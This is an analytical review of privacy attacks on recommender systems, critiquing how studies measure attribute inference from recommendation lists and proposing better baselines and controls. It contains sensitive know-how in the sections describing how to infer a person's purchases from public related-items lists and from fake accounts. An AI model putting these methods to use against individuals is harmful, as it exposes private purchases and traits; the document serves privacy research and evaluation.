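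Optimising for F1 can also distort the attack itself. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) examines classifiers that decide separately whether each label applies. If such a classifier has no useful information about a rare label, it maximises macro-F1 by assigning that label to everyone. An attacker who decided about each occupation separately could raise the score this way without learning anything about the users.

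### Why an AUC over 21 occupations can be high

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well an attacker ranks people. For a single class, it is the probability that a random member of the class gets a higher score than a random non-member, with ties counting as half. An attacker who gives everyone the same score has an AUC of 0.5, regardless of how common each class is. In the example with the two halves, the AUC is 0.71.

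For occupation, the attacker gives each user 21 scores, one per job, and there are two ways to compute an overall AUC from them. Macro-averaging computes an AUC for each job and takes the average, so an attacker who knows nothing about individuals gets 0.5. Micro-averaging pools all user-job pairs and measures how often a true pair outscores a false one. This compares scores across jobs, so an attacker can do well by knowing only which jobs are common.

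MovieLens 100K shows how well. *dataframes cheatsheet*, a programming guide that prints a summary of the dataset's user file, lists 196 students, 105 people with the occupation "other", 95 educators, 79 administrators and 67 engineers. These five groups contain 542 of the 943 users, or 57 per cent. Suppose that the attacker gives every user a score of 1 for each of these five occupations and 0 for the other 16. Then 57 per cent of the true pairs score 1. Each user also has 20 false pairs, which are spread almost evenly over the occupations, and only 22 per cent of them score 1. The micro-averaged AUC is

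½ × (1 + 0.57 − 0.22) = 0.68.

An attacker who ranks all 21 occupations by how common they are in the user file gets a pooled AUC of about 0.75. Every user gets the same 21 scores, so the attacker has not told any user apart from another. The same thing happens with gender if one pools the scores for "man" and "woman". When 72 per cent of users are men, an attacker who knows only that share gets 0.72 instead of 0.50.

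Beigi and colleagues chose micro-averaged AUC because the attribute values are unevenly distributed. *On Using Machine Learning to Identify Knowledge in API Reference Documentation* (2019) advises against micro-averaging for unbalanced data because it favours the common classes. The calculation above supports this advice. It also explains why occupation has the highest score of the three attributes in Beigi and colleagues' results, at 0.83, even though *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2022) concentrates on gender and age because earlier attacks had failed to infer occupation correctly.

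### The largest classes in MovieLens

Always guessing the largest class gives an accuracy equal to that class's share of users. GroupLens, the research group behind MovieLens, lists the categories in its documentation but not how many users are in each, so the shares have to come from another source.

| Attribute | Largest class in 1M | Largest class in 100K | Highest macro-F1 by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
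| Gender (2 classes) | men, 72% | men, 71% | 0.50 |
| Age (7 groups) | 25 to 34, 35% | probably 25 to 34, 33% | 0.14 |
| Occupation (21 classes) | college and graduate students, 13% | students, 21% | 0.05 |

Smucker and Chamani (2025) report in *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* that 71.7 per cent of MovieLens 1M users are men, and Ekstrand and Pera (2017) found that users in their late twenties and early thirties are the largest age group. The 35 and 13 per cent figures follow from the baselines of Slokom and colleagues, if those baselines are weighted F1 scores. For MovieLens 100K, *Privacy Preserving Recommendation System Based on Groups* (2013) reports that 71 per cent of users are men, which agrees with the 273 women listed in the user file. The share of students comes from the same file.

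The 100K dataset records exact ages, so each study chooses its own age groups, and the accuracy of the constant guess depends on that choice. The median age is 31, so when Beigi and colleagues used three groups, one of them everyone under 35, the constant guess was right for more than half of the users. An accuracy of 50 per cent on age would be worse than the constant guess with these three groups, though it would be impressive with the seven groups in the table.

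GroupLens also warns that users of the 1M dataset gave their details voluntarily and that nobody checked them, so attacks on this dataset are scored on whether they match what users said about themselves. One of the dataset's 21 occupations is "other or not specified", so an attack can get credit for a correct guess that doesn't reveal what the person does. GroupLens removed everyone with incomplete details from the 100K dataset, so everyone left in it was willing to disclose what the attacker is trying to infer.

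### Controls for a convincing study

A convincing study reports both the constant and the proportional guess, on the same users and with the same measure as the attack. Both are easy to calculate from the class shares, and the comparison can show that an attack does worse than guessing. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested attacks that use a trained model to fill in a missing attribute in a person's record. For race in their census data, the constant guess was right 78 per cent of the time, while three of the attacks were right 65, 6 and 6 per cent of the time.

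The study should also run the attack on random lists, ideally by shuffling the lists among the users so that each person's attributes are paired with somebody else's list, then training and testing the classifier again. Shuffling leaves the class shares and the popularity of each film unchanged and removes only the link between person and list. If the score hardly drops, the attack was not using that link. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times also shows how high a score chance alone can produce.

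If the attacker holds both the target's history and the recommendation list, the attack must be compared with a history-only attack, which uses the same classifier on the history without the list. For a list-only attack, the same comparison shows how much of the history's demographic signal the recommender passed on. Jayaraman and Evans make the equivalent comparison for trained models. Their control is imputation, which predicts the missing attribute from the rest of the record without access to the model. Most of the apparent leak from the models disappeared once they added this control.

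The control must have the same number of labelled users as the attack, because that number can affect the result. Jayaraman and Evans counted how many of the 100 hospital patients each method rated most likely to be Hispanic actually were. With 5,000 records to learn from, imputation, which does not use the model, was right about 62 per cent of the time, and the best attack that could only query the model about 60 per cent. With 50 records, imputation fell to 24 per cent and that attack to 33 per cent, while an attack that could read the model's inner workings still reached 50 per cent. The model was therefore most useful to an attacker with few examples, and the same may be true of a recommendation list.

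Finally, the study needs confidence intervals, because the test groups are small. For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* users, the 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*) to either side. Beigi and colleagues tested on a fifth of 943 users, about 189 people, so an accuracy of 0.72 would be uncertain by more than 6 percentage points each way. Zhang and Liu set aside a tenth of MovieLens 1M for testing, which would make the same accuracy uncertain by 3.6 points. They average several training runs, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty if every run uses the same test users.

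Macro-F1 over many classes is even noisier. The 16 less common occupations in MovieLens 100K have 25 users each on average, which leaves about five each in a test group of 189. One more correct guess among those five raises the occupation's recall by 20 percentage points, and macro-F1 gives that occupation the same weight as students. An interval for macro-F1 should therefore come from resampling the test users many times and recomputing the score each time. The most useful interval is for the difference in macro-F1 between the attack and the best guess on the same users.

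## Attacks that combine lists with other knowledge of the user

Early attacks inferred users' gender from their ratings, or inferred their purchases from lists that a website showed to everybody. When researchers later added a user's own recommendation list to an attribute inference attack, they also gave the attacker the user's history.

### Gender from ratings alone

In 2012 Weinsberg and colleagues showed that a recommender can infer a user's gender from film ratings alone, as long as a fairly small number of other users have stated theirs. *BlurM(or)e* (Strucks, Slokom and Larson, 2019) reimplemented the attack. It represented each MovieLens 1M user as a row of 3,706 numbers, one per film, with a 0 for every film the user had not rated. The researchers trained a classifier on nine tenths of the users, with their genders included, and used it to predict the gender of the rest. They did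 this ten times to cover every user.

The original attack, which used logistic regression, was right for 80.2 per cent of users. The constant guess is right for 71.7 per cent on this dataset, so using the ratings improved accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. The rebuilt attack was right for only 76 per cent of users, but this rose to 81 per cent when Strucks and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. This small change in data preparation shifted accuracy by more than half of the original attack's advantage over guessing, so a difference of a few points between two published attacks may mean very little.

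One of the original classifiers used only which films users had rated, not how highly they had rated them. It still had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.85 for logistic regression, so much of the information about gender lies in the choice of films. A recommendation list also names films without rating them, which made it plausible that a list could reveal gender too. But a list is much shorter than the average user's history in this dataset, which contains 166 rated films, and Strucks and colleagues found that the classifier improved with more ratings until a user had about 200.

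Ratings remain the usual input for attacks of this kind. *RAID*, published in 2025, gives a user's ratings of certain items as its example of the information an attacker uses against a recommender.

### Purchases from public related-items lists

A year before the ratings attack, *You Might Also Like*, by Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, showed that changes in shops' related-items lists can reveal a person's new purchases to somebody who already knows some of their old ones. Many shops show these lists next to each product to tell visitors what its buyers also bought. The attack can expose one person's purchases even though every visitor sees the same list for a product and each list combines the purchases of many people.

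Suppose that Anna has publicly reviewed four obscure books, on canal locks, Welsh grammar, tram timetables and beekeeping. The attacker then does the following:

1. Save the related-items lists of the four books every day.
2. Compare them with the earlier lists, and note each book that has appeared or moved up.
3. Count on how many of the four lists each of these books has risen.
4. If the count reaches a chosen threshold, conclude that Anna has just acquired the book.

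If a book about gout enters all four lists in the same week, someone who owns all four books has probably bought it, and Anna may be the only one who does. The attack works best when the known books are obscure, because one purchase can reorder the list of a book with a dozen owners but hardly affects a bestseller's. It also works better when the known books are unlike one another. Fans of a series tend to own every volume, so a new book that rises on every volume's list is little more informative than one that rises on a single list.

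The attacker can get the known purchases from public reviews, from the "verified purchase" label that Amazon puts on some of them, or from the favourite books in a Facebook profile, all without access to customer records.

Calandrino and colleagues tested the attack on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site that updated its related-items lists daily. They chose three very active users, assumed the attacker knew 200 random books from each user's collection, and watched the lists for four months. With a low threshold, the attack made 58 inferences per user, and 50 per cent were right. Raising the threshold cut this to 6 inferences per user but increased accuracy to 90 per cent. These users added 30 to 40 books a month, so the attack found about a fifth of their new books at the low threshold and about 4 per cent at the high one. Many of the errors came from public libraries with accounts on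 the site. A library with thousands of books may own every book the attacker knows the target owns, so the attacker can mistake the library's new books for the target's.

Three users are too few for a precise estimate, so Calandrino and colleagues also simulated a recommender similar to Amazon's using Netflix film ratings. The attacker knew half of each user's ratings and targeted users for whom that half contained at least 100 ratings. At 90 per cent accuracy, the attack recovered 4.5 per cent of the ratings these users made in one month.

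On Amazon, the researchers could check an inference only if the customer later reviewed the item. One regular reviewer had written about many gay-themed books and films. Within a day, another gay-themed film moved into the related-items lists of five items he had reviewed, and the algorithm inferred that he had bought it. He reviewed the film within a month. The attack revealed a purchase, but the reviews it started from had already revealed more about him than the purchase did.

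The experiment closest to attribute inference used Hunch, a recommendation site that asked users multiple-choice questions about themselves. Hunch kept each user's answers private but published statistics on how often any two answers went together. An attacker who already knew some of a user's answers could infer others by watching for statistics that changed at the same time. In a test on five volunteers, using a cautious setting, the attack recovered a third of the hidden answers without error.

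In a simulation with eight users, the attack correctly inferred 74 per cent of the hidden answers. A Bayesian predictor that used the same statistics, but not changes over time, correctly inferred only 34 per cent. The comparison is unfair to the predictor because the simulated users picked each answer at random according to its overall frequency, so there was no connection between their answers to different questions that a predictor could have used.

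The comparison still shows how this attack differs from attribute inference. Guessing someone's gender from a list is a prediction based on what similar people have in common, and it can work for someone the attacker has never come across. The attack on related-items lists detects the trace of one person's purchase. As Calandrino and colleagues point out, it works better if nobody in the database resembles the target, and not at all if the target isn't in the database. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a recommendation list reveals gender or age.

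Calandrino and colleagues also describe an attack that uses the personalised lists of fake accounts. Some recommenders find the *k* users most similar to a customer and suggest what those users bought. An attacker who knows about eight of the target's purchases creates *k* fake accounts with those same purchases. The *k* users most similar to any fake account will then usually be the other fake accounts and the target. In that case, any item recommended to a fake account that isn't among the eight must come from the target's history.

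Beigi and colleagues later cited this work and three others for the claim that an attacker with the system's output and unlimited extra knowledge can extract a user's entire history. The fake accounts might recover nearly all of a history from a simple recommender, but the attacks that Calandrino and colleagues measured recovered only a small part.

### Training data and past clicks

Later attacks used people's own lists for other purposes. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that tries to infer whether a recommender's training data included a particular person. The attacker has the person's history and a ranked list of up to 100 recommended items. It represents each item as a vector and calculates the difference between the average vector of the history and that of the recommendations. If the training data included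 the person, the recommendations should resemble the history and the difference should be small. To learn what counts as small, the attacker builds a substitute recommender, knowing whose data it was trained on, and trains a small neural network on the differences.

The attack had an AUC of up to 0.998 on MovieLens 1M when the substitute used the same algorithm as the real recommender and similar data. When the algorithms differed, the attack sometimes did no better than chance. On Amazon music data, three of the six mismatched pairs of algorithms gave AUCs between 0.49 and 0.55.

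The highest scores are due in large part to the design of the experiment. Everybody outside the training data received the same list of the most popular items, so the attacker only had to distinguish personal lists from that one. When Zhang, Ren and colleagues instead gave these people a random tenth of a larger pool of popular items, the AUC for matrix factorisation, one of the three algorithms they tested, fell to about 0.5 on all three datasets.

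In this attack, the list adds information that even the complete history lacks, because recommendations that closely match the history can show that a company used it for training. When inferring gender, by contrast, a list computed from the history adds no information for an attacker who has the whole history. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), a survey, notes that in practice an attacker may see only the list, without scores or other details of the model, and may then have to rely on indirect evidence such as how the recommended items relate to past ones.

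Xin and colleagues tried to recover the click history itself. Their attack uses ten items that a site showed someone to guess that person's five preceding clicks. Unlike the other attacks in this section, it needs no further data about the target, but it must be trained on what other people saw and clicked. Xin and colleagues used 80 per cent of the users in each dataset for this. One neural network condenses the ten items into one or more vectors, and a second turns these into guesses. The best versions guess the most recent click first and work backwards.

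The best version recovered 23.59 per cent of the clicks on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and 87.72 per cent on the news collection MIND. Xin and colleagues call this measure "Recall@10", and it gives the attacker ten guesses for each of the five clicks, or 50 per person. These 50 guesses contained an average of 1.2 of the five clicks on Zhihu and 4.4 on MIND.

The Zhihu result is much less alarming than the paper's claim that an attacker can exactly infer more than 20 per cent of "user privacy". The MIND result looks stronger, but the results tables don't include an attacker who ignores the ten items and names the most-clicked articles. Such an attacker might do well with 50 guesses, because many readers of a news site click the same few stories. Without that comparison, one can't tell how much the ten items contributed.

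An attacker could in principle feed the recovered clicks into a classifier like the one that infers gender from ratings, though Xin and colleagues did not try this. The recovered clicks can't contain more information about gender than the items the attacker guessed them from. But recovering the clicks first might help an attacker who has no labelled lists but does have labelled histories, which are available in public datasets.

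### A history and a list in one vector

Beigi and colleagues brought recommendation lists into attribute inference because they wanted to build a safer recommender. Earlier defences disguised a user's history before the recommender received it. Beigi and colleagues objected that the user will later accept some of the recommendations, for example by buying the products, and that these additions to the history could again reveal the user's gender, age or occupation. They therefore studied the items a user has rated together with those the system recommends.

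An internal attacker guides the training of the protected recommender, and an external attacker produces all the published privacy scores. The internal attacker is part of the recommender and has access to its embeddings. It uses a recurrent neural network, which processes the embeddings of all the films in the user's history and list one at a time and keeps a running summary. The attacker combines this summary with the user's own embedding to estimate a probability for each gender, age group and occupation. The external attacker can't see the embeddings, so the published scores don't measure how much more somebody with access to them could infer.

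The external attacker is a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Its input is a vector with 1,682 positions, one for each film in MovieLens 100K. Beigi and colleagues trained it on the complete histories of 80 per cent of the users. For each of the remaining users, they removed 35 randomly chosen films from the history and put the top 35 recommendations in their place. They repeated this with 40 and 45 films. The average user has rated 106 films, so after the first swap the vector marks about 71 films from the history and 35 from the list. (Some users have rated as few as 20 films, and Beigi and colleagues do not explain how they removed 35 from those.)

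The classifier is therefore not trained on any recommendation lists. It learns what men's and women's histories look like, then treats recommended films as if the user had rated them. This is a reasonable way to imitate the future history of a user who accepts every recommendation, but it is a poor test of what a list reveals, because the attacker cannot learn how men's lists differ from women's.

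The history that remains after the swap is missing some films. Beigi and colleagues also withhold films from the recommender so that they can test its recommendations on them. If these are the same films, as the description suggests, the recommender worked from the same incomplete history that the attacker has, and its list can't reveal anything about the missing films.

Zhang and colleagues present the other attribute attack in *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*. They use MovieLens 100K and the same three age groups as Beigi and colleagues, but they add the recommendations to the history without removing anything. Each film is a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, and the attacker's input is the sum of these vectors over the history and the list. With lists of 5 to 30 films, the recommendations make up about 5 to 22 per cent of the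 films in an average user's vector.

Both designs mark recommended films and films the user has rated in the same way in the input vector, so the classifier can't give the list and the history different weights. Neither paper reports how well the attacker would do with the list or the history alone, so the scores don't show how much the lists contributed.

### The scores without protection

Against the unprotected recommender, Beigi and colleagues' external attacker had a micro-averaged AUC of 0.766 for gender, 0.705 for age and 0.833 for occupation. An attacker who knows only how common each value is would get about 0.71 for gender and 0.75 for occupation. For age, always guessing the under-35 group would give 0.63 if half of the users are that young and 0.70 if 60 per cent are. The attack did somewhat better than such guessing on gender and occupation, and perhaps hardly better on age,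 even though it had most of the user's history.

These three scores are also identical to four decimal places whether the experimenters swapped 35, 40 or 45 films. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, because each swap changes the attacker's input. Beigi and colleagues write that the AUC falls for every system as the number of films grows, but in their table it falls only for the three protected systems. The accuracy of the unprotected recommendations does change, from 0.156 to 0.145. Perhaps the researchers ran the attack on the unprotected system only once and copied the result, possibly using the original histories without any recommended films. If so, the unprotected scores would not measure the effect of the lists, and the comparison would also be unfair, because only the protected systems would have lost real ratings to the swap.

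Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores for two unprotected recommenders, BPR and GCN. BPR uses only users' ratings. GCN is a graph neural network that builds each user's vector from the vectors of the films they have rated. It is trained on users' gender, age and occupation as well as their ratings.

| Attribute | Recommender | 5 films | 10 films | 15 films | 20 films | 25 films | 30 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
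| Gender | BPR | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.808 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.801 |
| Gender | GCN | 0.851 | 0.836 | 0.891 | 0.880 | 0.862 | 0.869 |
| Age | BPR | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.699 | 0.720 | 0.676 | 0.693 |
| Age | GCN | 0.697 | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.725 | 0.735 | 0.746 |
| Occupation | BPR | 0.276 | 0.277 | 0.264 | 0.263 | 0.289 | 0.267 |
| Occupation | GCN | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.267 | 0.272 | 0.270 |

Zhang and colleagues don't say how they average F1 over the classes, but the scores in the table are probably accuracies, meaning the share of people whom the attacker labelled correctly. F1 equals accuracy if every user receives exactly one label and the decisions for all classes are pooled before computing it. The scores for the four other types of classifier they tried look like accuracies, because about nine tenths of them are whole multiples of 1/189, after rounding, and the test group, a fifth of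 the 943 users, has 189 people. The same check doesn't work for the figures in the table because they are averages over five runs.

Guessing the same answer for every user is right for 71 per cent of users on gender, more than half on age and 21 per cent on occupation. With BPR, the attack beats this baseline by 6 to 10 percentage points on gender and by 5 to 8 on occupation. The gain on gender is about the same as Weinsberg and colleagues achieved with ratings alone, although on a larger dataset, so it is no evidence that the list helped.

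The choice of classifier mattered much more than the length of the list. With five recommendations from BPR, a decision tree scored 65 per cent on gender, a Gaussian process 67 per cent, a nearest-neighbour classifier 56 per cent and naive Bayes 44 per cent. If these figures are accuracies, all four did worse than always guessing "man". They also did worse than a constant guess on age and occupation. A low score in such an experiment may only mean that the attacker used an unsuitable classifier.

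Lengthening the list from 5 to 30 films made no consistent difference to the scores for BPR, as one would expect if the history supplies nearly all of the information. For GCN, the score on age rose from 0.697 to 0.746. These results don't support Zhang and colleagues' own statement that the attack gets slightly weaker as the list grows, which they suggest happens because additional recommendations act as noise.

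Comparing BPR with GCN shows more about what the lists contribute, because the attacker has the same kind of classifier and the same users' histories with both, and only the recommended films differ. Averaged over the six list lengths, the attack scores 7 points higher on gender and 3 points higher on age with GCN than with BPR, and the same on occupation. If these gains are real, they must come from the lists.

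Zhang and colleagues say GCN protects privacy less well because its input includes personal attributes. This is plausible, since its recommendations can then reveal a user's gender even if the user's history doesn't. But GCN and BPR also compute recommendations differently, and another result in the paper doesn't fit the explanation well. When their own system received the true attributes but added noise during training, the attack scored only 0.791 on gender with lists of five films, which is lower than for BPR. The attributes also didn't make occupation easier to infer, although GCN received that too. The 7-point difference corresponds to only 13 people in a test group of 189, so chance may account for part of it.

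## The first test with lists alone

In 2022, Slokom and colleagues tested what an attacker could infer about a user's gender, age, occupation and location from a recommendation list alone, without the user's history. They also tested whether a list reveals more about an attribute when the recommender used that attribute. They trained the same recommender on histories alone and then again with one attribute added, and ran the same attack on both sets of lists.

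The experiment used MovieLens 100K, MovieLens 1M and a Last.fm collection. The researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as interest in a film, ignored lower ratings, and kept only users with at least 20 films or artists left. They used the most recent tenth of each user's history to test the recommendations. Each user then got a list of 50 items.

### How a factorization machine uses an attribute

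The recommender was a factorization machine, a relative of matrix factorization that accepts any kind of input. Every possible input, such as a user, a film or a gender, has its own embedding. To score a film for a user, it computes the dot product of the embeddings for each pair of inputs that apply, and adds up the results.

For a user called Anna, the inputs are normally just "Anna" and the film. If the recommender also gets her gender, there are three pairs: Anna and the film, "woman" and the film, and Anna and "woman". The last pair contributes the same number to every film's score, so it can't change the order of Anna's list. What matters for the order is

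b(film) + v(film) · (v(Anna) + v(woman)),

where v stands for an embedding and b is a number for each film that mostly reflects its popularity. Training on gender therefore adds one shared vector to every woman's own vector, and another to every man's. A film that lies in the direction of the shared vector moves up for all women at once.

This doesn't necessarily make the lists more revealing. If Anna's history already shows a taste that is common among women, her own vector can represent it without the shared one. The attribute should matter most for users with little history, whom this experiment excluded.

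The recommender received the attribute of every user, including the people whose attributes the classifier later had to guess. The experiment therefore models a service that knows its customers' gender and may reveal it through their lists. It doesn't show what happens to a customer who left the field blank.

### Effects on the recommendations

The table shows recommendation quality (nDCG) and the number of different items that appeared on at least one user's list.

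| Dataset | Attribute used in training | nDCG | Different items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | none | 0.089 | 970 |
| | gender | 0.104 | 825 |
| | age | 0.100 | 867 |
| | occupation | 0.098 | 1,008 |
| | US state | 0.102 | 1,009 |
| MovieLens 1M | none | 0.074 | 1,988 |
| | gender | 0.073 | 1,703 |
| | age | 0.072 | 1,583 |
| | occupation | 0.072 | 1,606 |
| | US state | 0.077 | 2,002 |
| Last.fm | none | 0.199 | 4,508 |
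| | gender | 0.208 | 3,866 |
| | continent | 0.202 | 4,010 |
| | EU or rest | 0.210 | 3,044 |

Every attribute improved the recommendations on MovieLens 100K and Last.fm, but on MovieLens 1M only the user's state did. The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size, because the precision figures in the same evaluation can't be right. The average MovieLens 100K user has 96 films, so fewer than 10 of them are in the test set. Even if every list of 50 were perfect, precision would average below 0.2, but the paper reports 0.29 to 0.33.

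Most attributes also made the recommendations less varied. Gender, for example, cut the number of different films recommended on MovieLens 100K by 15 per cent. This may be because all women share one vector in the formula and all men another, which tends to make the lists within each group more alike. State had little effect on the number of different films. It has 52 values, so fewer people share each vector.

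### What the classifier recovered

The researchers used logistic regression for the attack and tested it on each fifth of the users in turn. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did slightly worse.

| Dataset | Attribute | Constant guess | Attack, attribute not used in training | Attack, attribute used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | gender | 0.420 | 0.486 | 0.535 |
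| | age | 0.166 | 0.242 | 0.222 |
| | occupation | 0.074 | 0.110 | 0.136 |
| | US state | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| MovieLens 1M | gender | 0.419 | 0.496 | 0.502 |
| | age | 0.182 | 0.234 | 0.243 |
| | occupation | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| | US state | 0.057 | 0.068 | 0.070 |
| Last.fm | gender | 0.367 | 0.494 | 0.508 |
| | continent | 0.355 | 0.391 | 0.392 |
| | EU or rest | 0.342 | 0.502 | 0.502 |

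Slokom and colleagues label all of these scores macro-F1. The attack beat the constant guess in every row, and they conclude that recommendation lists carry a weak but consistent signal about the user.

For gender, the table doesn't support this conclusion. The proportional guess has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and without gender in training the attack scored lower than that on all three datasets. An attacker could get the same scores without seeing any lists, by labelling a random share of users as women and the rest as men. Labelling 14 per cent as women gives a macro-F1 of 0.486 on MovieLens 100K, 20 per cent gives 0.496 on MovieLens 1M, and 32 per cent gives 0.494 on Last.fm.

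These scores don't prove that the lists were uninformative. When most users are men, a logistic regression with weak evidence will classify nearly every user as a man, which lowers its macro-F1 even if the evidence is real. The gender results are consistent both with lists that reveal nothing and with lists that would reveal something to a better attacker.

The columns for age, occupation, state and continent seem to contain weighted F1 scores instead of macro-F1, as noted earlier for age. If so, the proportional guess would score at least 0.20 for age on MovieLens 1M and about 0.09 for occupation on MovieLens 100K. The attack's scores of 0.234 and 0.110 would still be better than guessing, but by less than the table suggests.

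### Does an attribute survive?

Slokom and colleagues say that an attribute "survives" from the training data into the lists if the attack's score rises by a relatively high percentage when the recommender uses that attribute. Survival therefore measures only how much more the lists reveal than they would without the attribute in the training data. On MovieLens 100K, the score rose by 38 per cent for state, 24 per cent for occupation and 10 per cent for gender.

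Percentages also make small changes look large. The 38 per cent rise for state, for example, is from 0.042 to 0.058. The standard deviation of scores across the five test groups was as high as 0.033, and ten of the eleven changes are smaller than that. The exception is the gender score on MovieLens 100K, which rose by 0.049, from slightly below the proportional guess to clearly above it. An average over five groups is more reliable than a single group's score, so this is some evidence that training on gender made those lists more revealing. But one change of this size among eleven comparisons isn't very surprising, and the gender score rose by only 0.006 on the much larger MovieLens 1M.

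How well an attribute survived in the recommendation lists also had no clear connection with how much it improved them. On MovieLens 100K, including age improved the recommendations, but the attack on age did worse. On MovieLens 1M, including gender and age made the recommendations slightly worse, while the attack scores rose a little.

### Shorter lists and a stronger attack

Slokom (2024) returned to the question in a doctoral thesis, *Towards Purpose-Aware Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Predictive Applications*. The thesis describes an attacker who intercepts recommendations on an unprotected network connection and finds some users' attributes on social media. The test uses the same users and the same kind of recommender as the 2022 paper, but lists of only 5 or 10 items. The attacker learns from 70 per cent of the users and is tested on the rest. The scores for constant guesses are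 consistent with macro-F1 in every column, so the best possible guess without the lists is easy to work out.

| Dataset | Attribute | Best guess | 5 items, not used in training | 5 items, used in training | 10 items, not used in training | 10 items, used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | gender | 0.50 | 0.502 | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.527 |
| | age (5 groups) | 0.20 | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.188 | 0.211 |
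| | occupation | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| | US state | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| MovieLens 1M | gender | 0.50 | 0.616 | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.652 |
| | age (4 groups) | 0.25 | 0.367 | 0.403 | 0.373 | 0.440 |
| | occupation | 0.05 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| | US state | 0.02 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Last.fm | gender | 0.50 | 0.502 | 0.558 | 0.516 | 0.543 |
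| | continent | 0.17 | 0.172 | 0.203 | 0.221 | 0.243 |
| | EU or rest | 0.50 | 0.511 | 0.620 | 0.564 | 0.625 |

The results for MovieLens 1M are much stronger than in 2022. Lists of five films gave a macro-F1 of 0.616 on gender and 0.367 on age. The test group had about 1,700 people, so chance would move a score by perhaps 0.02 or 0.03, far less than the gap between these scores and the best guess. The leak does not depend on one type of recommender. Slokom also tested two nearest-neighbour methods and ordinary matrix factorisation, and on this dataset the attack beat the best guess on gender, age and occupation with all of them. It even reached 0.262 on age with lists of the ten most popular films, presumably because those lists leave out films the user has already seen.

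Lists of ten films revealed much more than lists of fifty, which is odd because shortening a list can't add information. The most likely explanation is that the 2022 attack missed most of the information in the lists. In the thesis, the classifier's input has one position for each film, with a 1 if the film is on the list and a 0 if it isn't. The 2022 paper doesn't say how it presented the lists to the classifier. If it used the films' catalogue numbers, the logistic regression would have treated them as quantities, with film 2,000 counting twice as much as film 1,000, and could have learned very little. That is only a guess, but the Last.fm results also suggest that the earlier attack was weak. In both experiments, giving the recommender data on whether a user lived in the EU cut the number of different artists by about a third, so the lists must have changed considerably. The 2022 attack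 scored 0.502 before and after this change, while the attack in the thesis rose from 0.511 to 0.620 with lists of five.

In the thesis, training on gender slightly lowered the attack's score on MovieLens 100K, so the largest rise from 2022 didn't recur. That test group had only about 250 people, so neither result is conclusive. The best evidence for survival is now the attack's score for age on MovieLens 1M, which rose by 0.067 with lists of ten. On Last.fm, all three attributes became easier to infer at both list lengths, but that test group had only 251 people. The thesis gives no spread for any of these scores.

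Slokom also compared the classifier's predicted probability of each Last.fm user's gender with the truth, before and after the recommender received everyone's gender. For a small group of users, the prediction became much more accurate, a change that an average over all users can hide. Slokom found no visible correlation between how good a user's recommendations were and how easily the classifier could infer that user's gender.

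### An earlier test on gender

Edizel, Bonchi and colleagues (2020), in *FaiRecSys*, had already tried to predict gender from lists as a way of measuring bias, so the 2022 study was probably not the first list-only attack. They trained a matrix factorisation recommender on a random half of the films that each MovieLens 1M user had rated above 3. The attacker was a random forest whose input, as in the later thesis, recorded only which films were on a list.

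Edizel and colleagues measured the balanced error rate, which is 1 minus the macro recall, so guessing without the lists gives 0.50. The attack had an error rate of 0.32 with lists of 10 films, 0.31 with 20 and 0.29 with 50. Lists of 50 films from this dataset can therefore reveal a good deal about gender, which makes it even more likely that the near-chance score from 2022 was due to a weak attacker.

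Part of the success may come from how the researchers set the attacker's threshold for calling someone a woman. They chose the threshold with the lowest balanced error on a separate tenth of the users, which stops the classifier from calling everyone a man. Zhang and Liu, who report accuracy instead, classified at most 71 per cent of users correctly with lists alone on the same dataset, slightly fewer than calling everyone a man would. The earlier example with the romance films showed that lists can leak gender even when accuracy is this low.

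The same attack worked far better on Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion forums called subreddits. The data covered 32,148 people who had stated their gender, and the recommender suggested further subreddits based on where they had commented. The error rate was 0.17 with 10 suggestions and 0.09 with 50. Many subreddits attract mostly one gender, and the recommendations increased the imbalance. Women made up 90 per cent of commenters in a make-up subreddit, but 97 per cent of those who were recommended it. For a subreddit about careers in computer science, the share of men rose from 84 to 90 per cent.

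The Reddit figures may be too high for ordinary users. The dataset could include only people who had stated their gender in subreddits that allow this, and they may choose more gender-specific forums than other users do. Still, the difference between the two datasets is large enough to suggest that the kind of item matters a great deal, and that a list of forums can reveal gender much more reliably than a list of films.

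### Location

The evidence on location is weaker. In the thesis, the attack on the user's US state scored between 0.013 and 0.020 with the factorization machine, while the proportional guess gets about 0.019. A shortage of examples may partly explain this, since the attacker had an average of 11 labelled users per state on MovieLens 100K. But the scores were hardly better on MovieLens 1M, which provided about 77 per state.

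Larger regions are easier to infer, at least from music. When the recommender did not use location, the attack on whether a Last.fm user lived in the EU scored between 0.50 and 0.56 across the four personalised recommenders in the thesis. With 251 test users, an uncertainty of about 0.06 either way would cover most of that advantage over guessing. The scores of 0.620 and 0.625 came only after the recommender had received the answer as input. Continent was slightly above the best guess even without this help. (The thesis mentions seven continents, but its constant guess fits a test group with people from six, so the best guess is 0.17.)

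*Privacy in Recommender Systems*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also tried to infer location from recommendations alone. It concludes that this is possible, but that success depends on the recommendations and on how precise the location has to be. The attack was again less successful with regions of the United States. Americans in different states have access to much the same films, so a film list may contain little information about where its owner lives.

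## Lists plus public knowledge about the items

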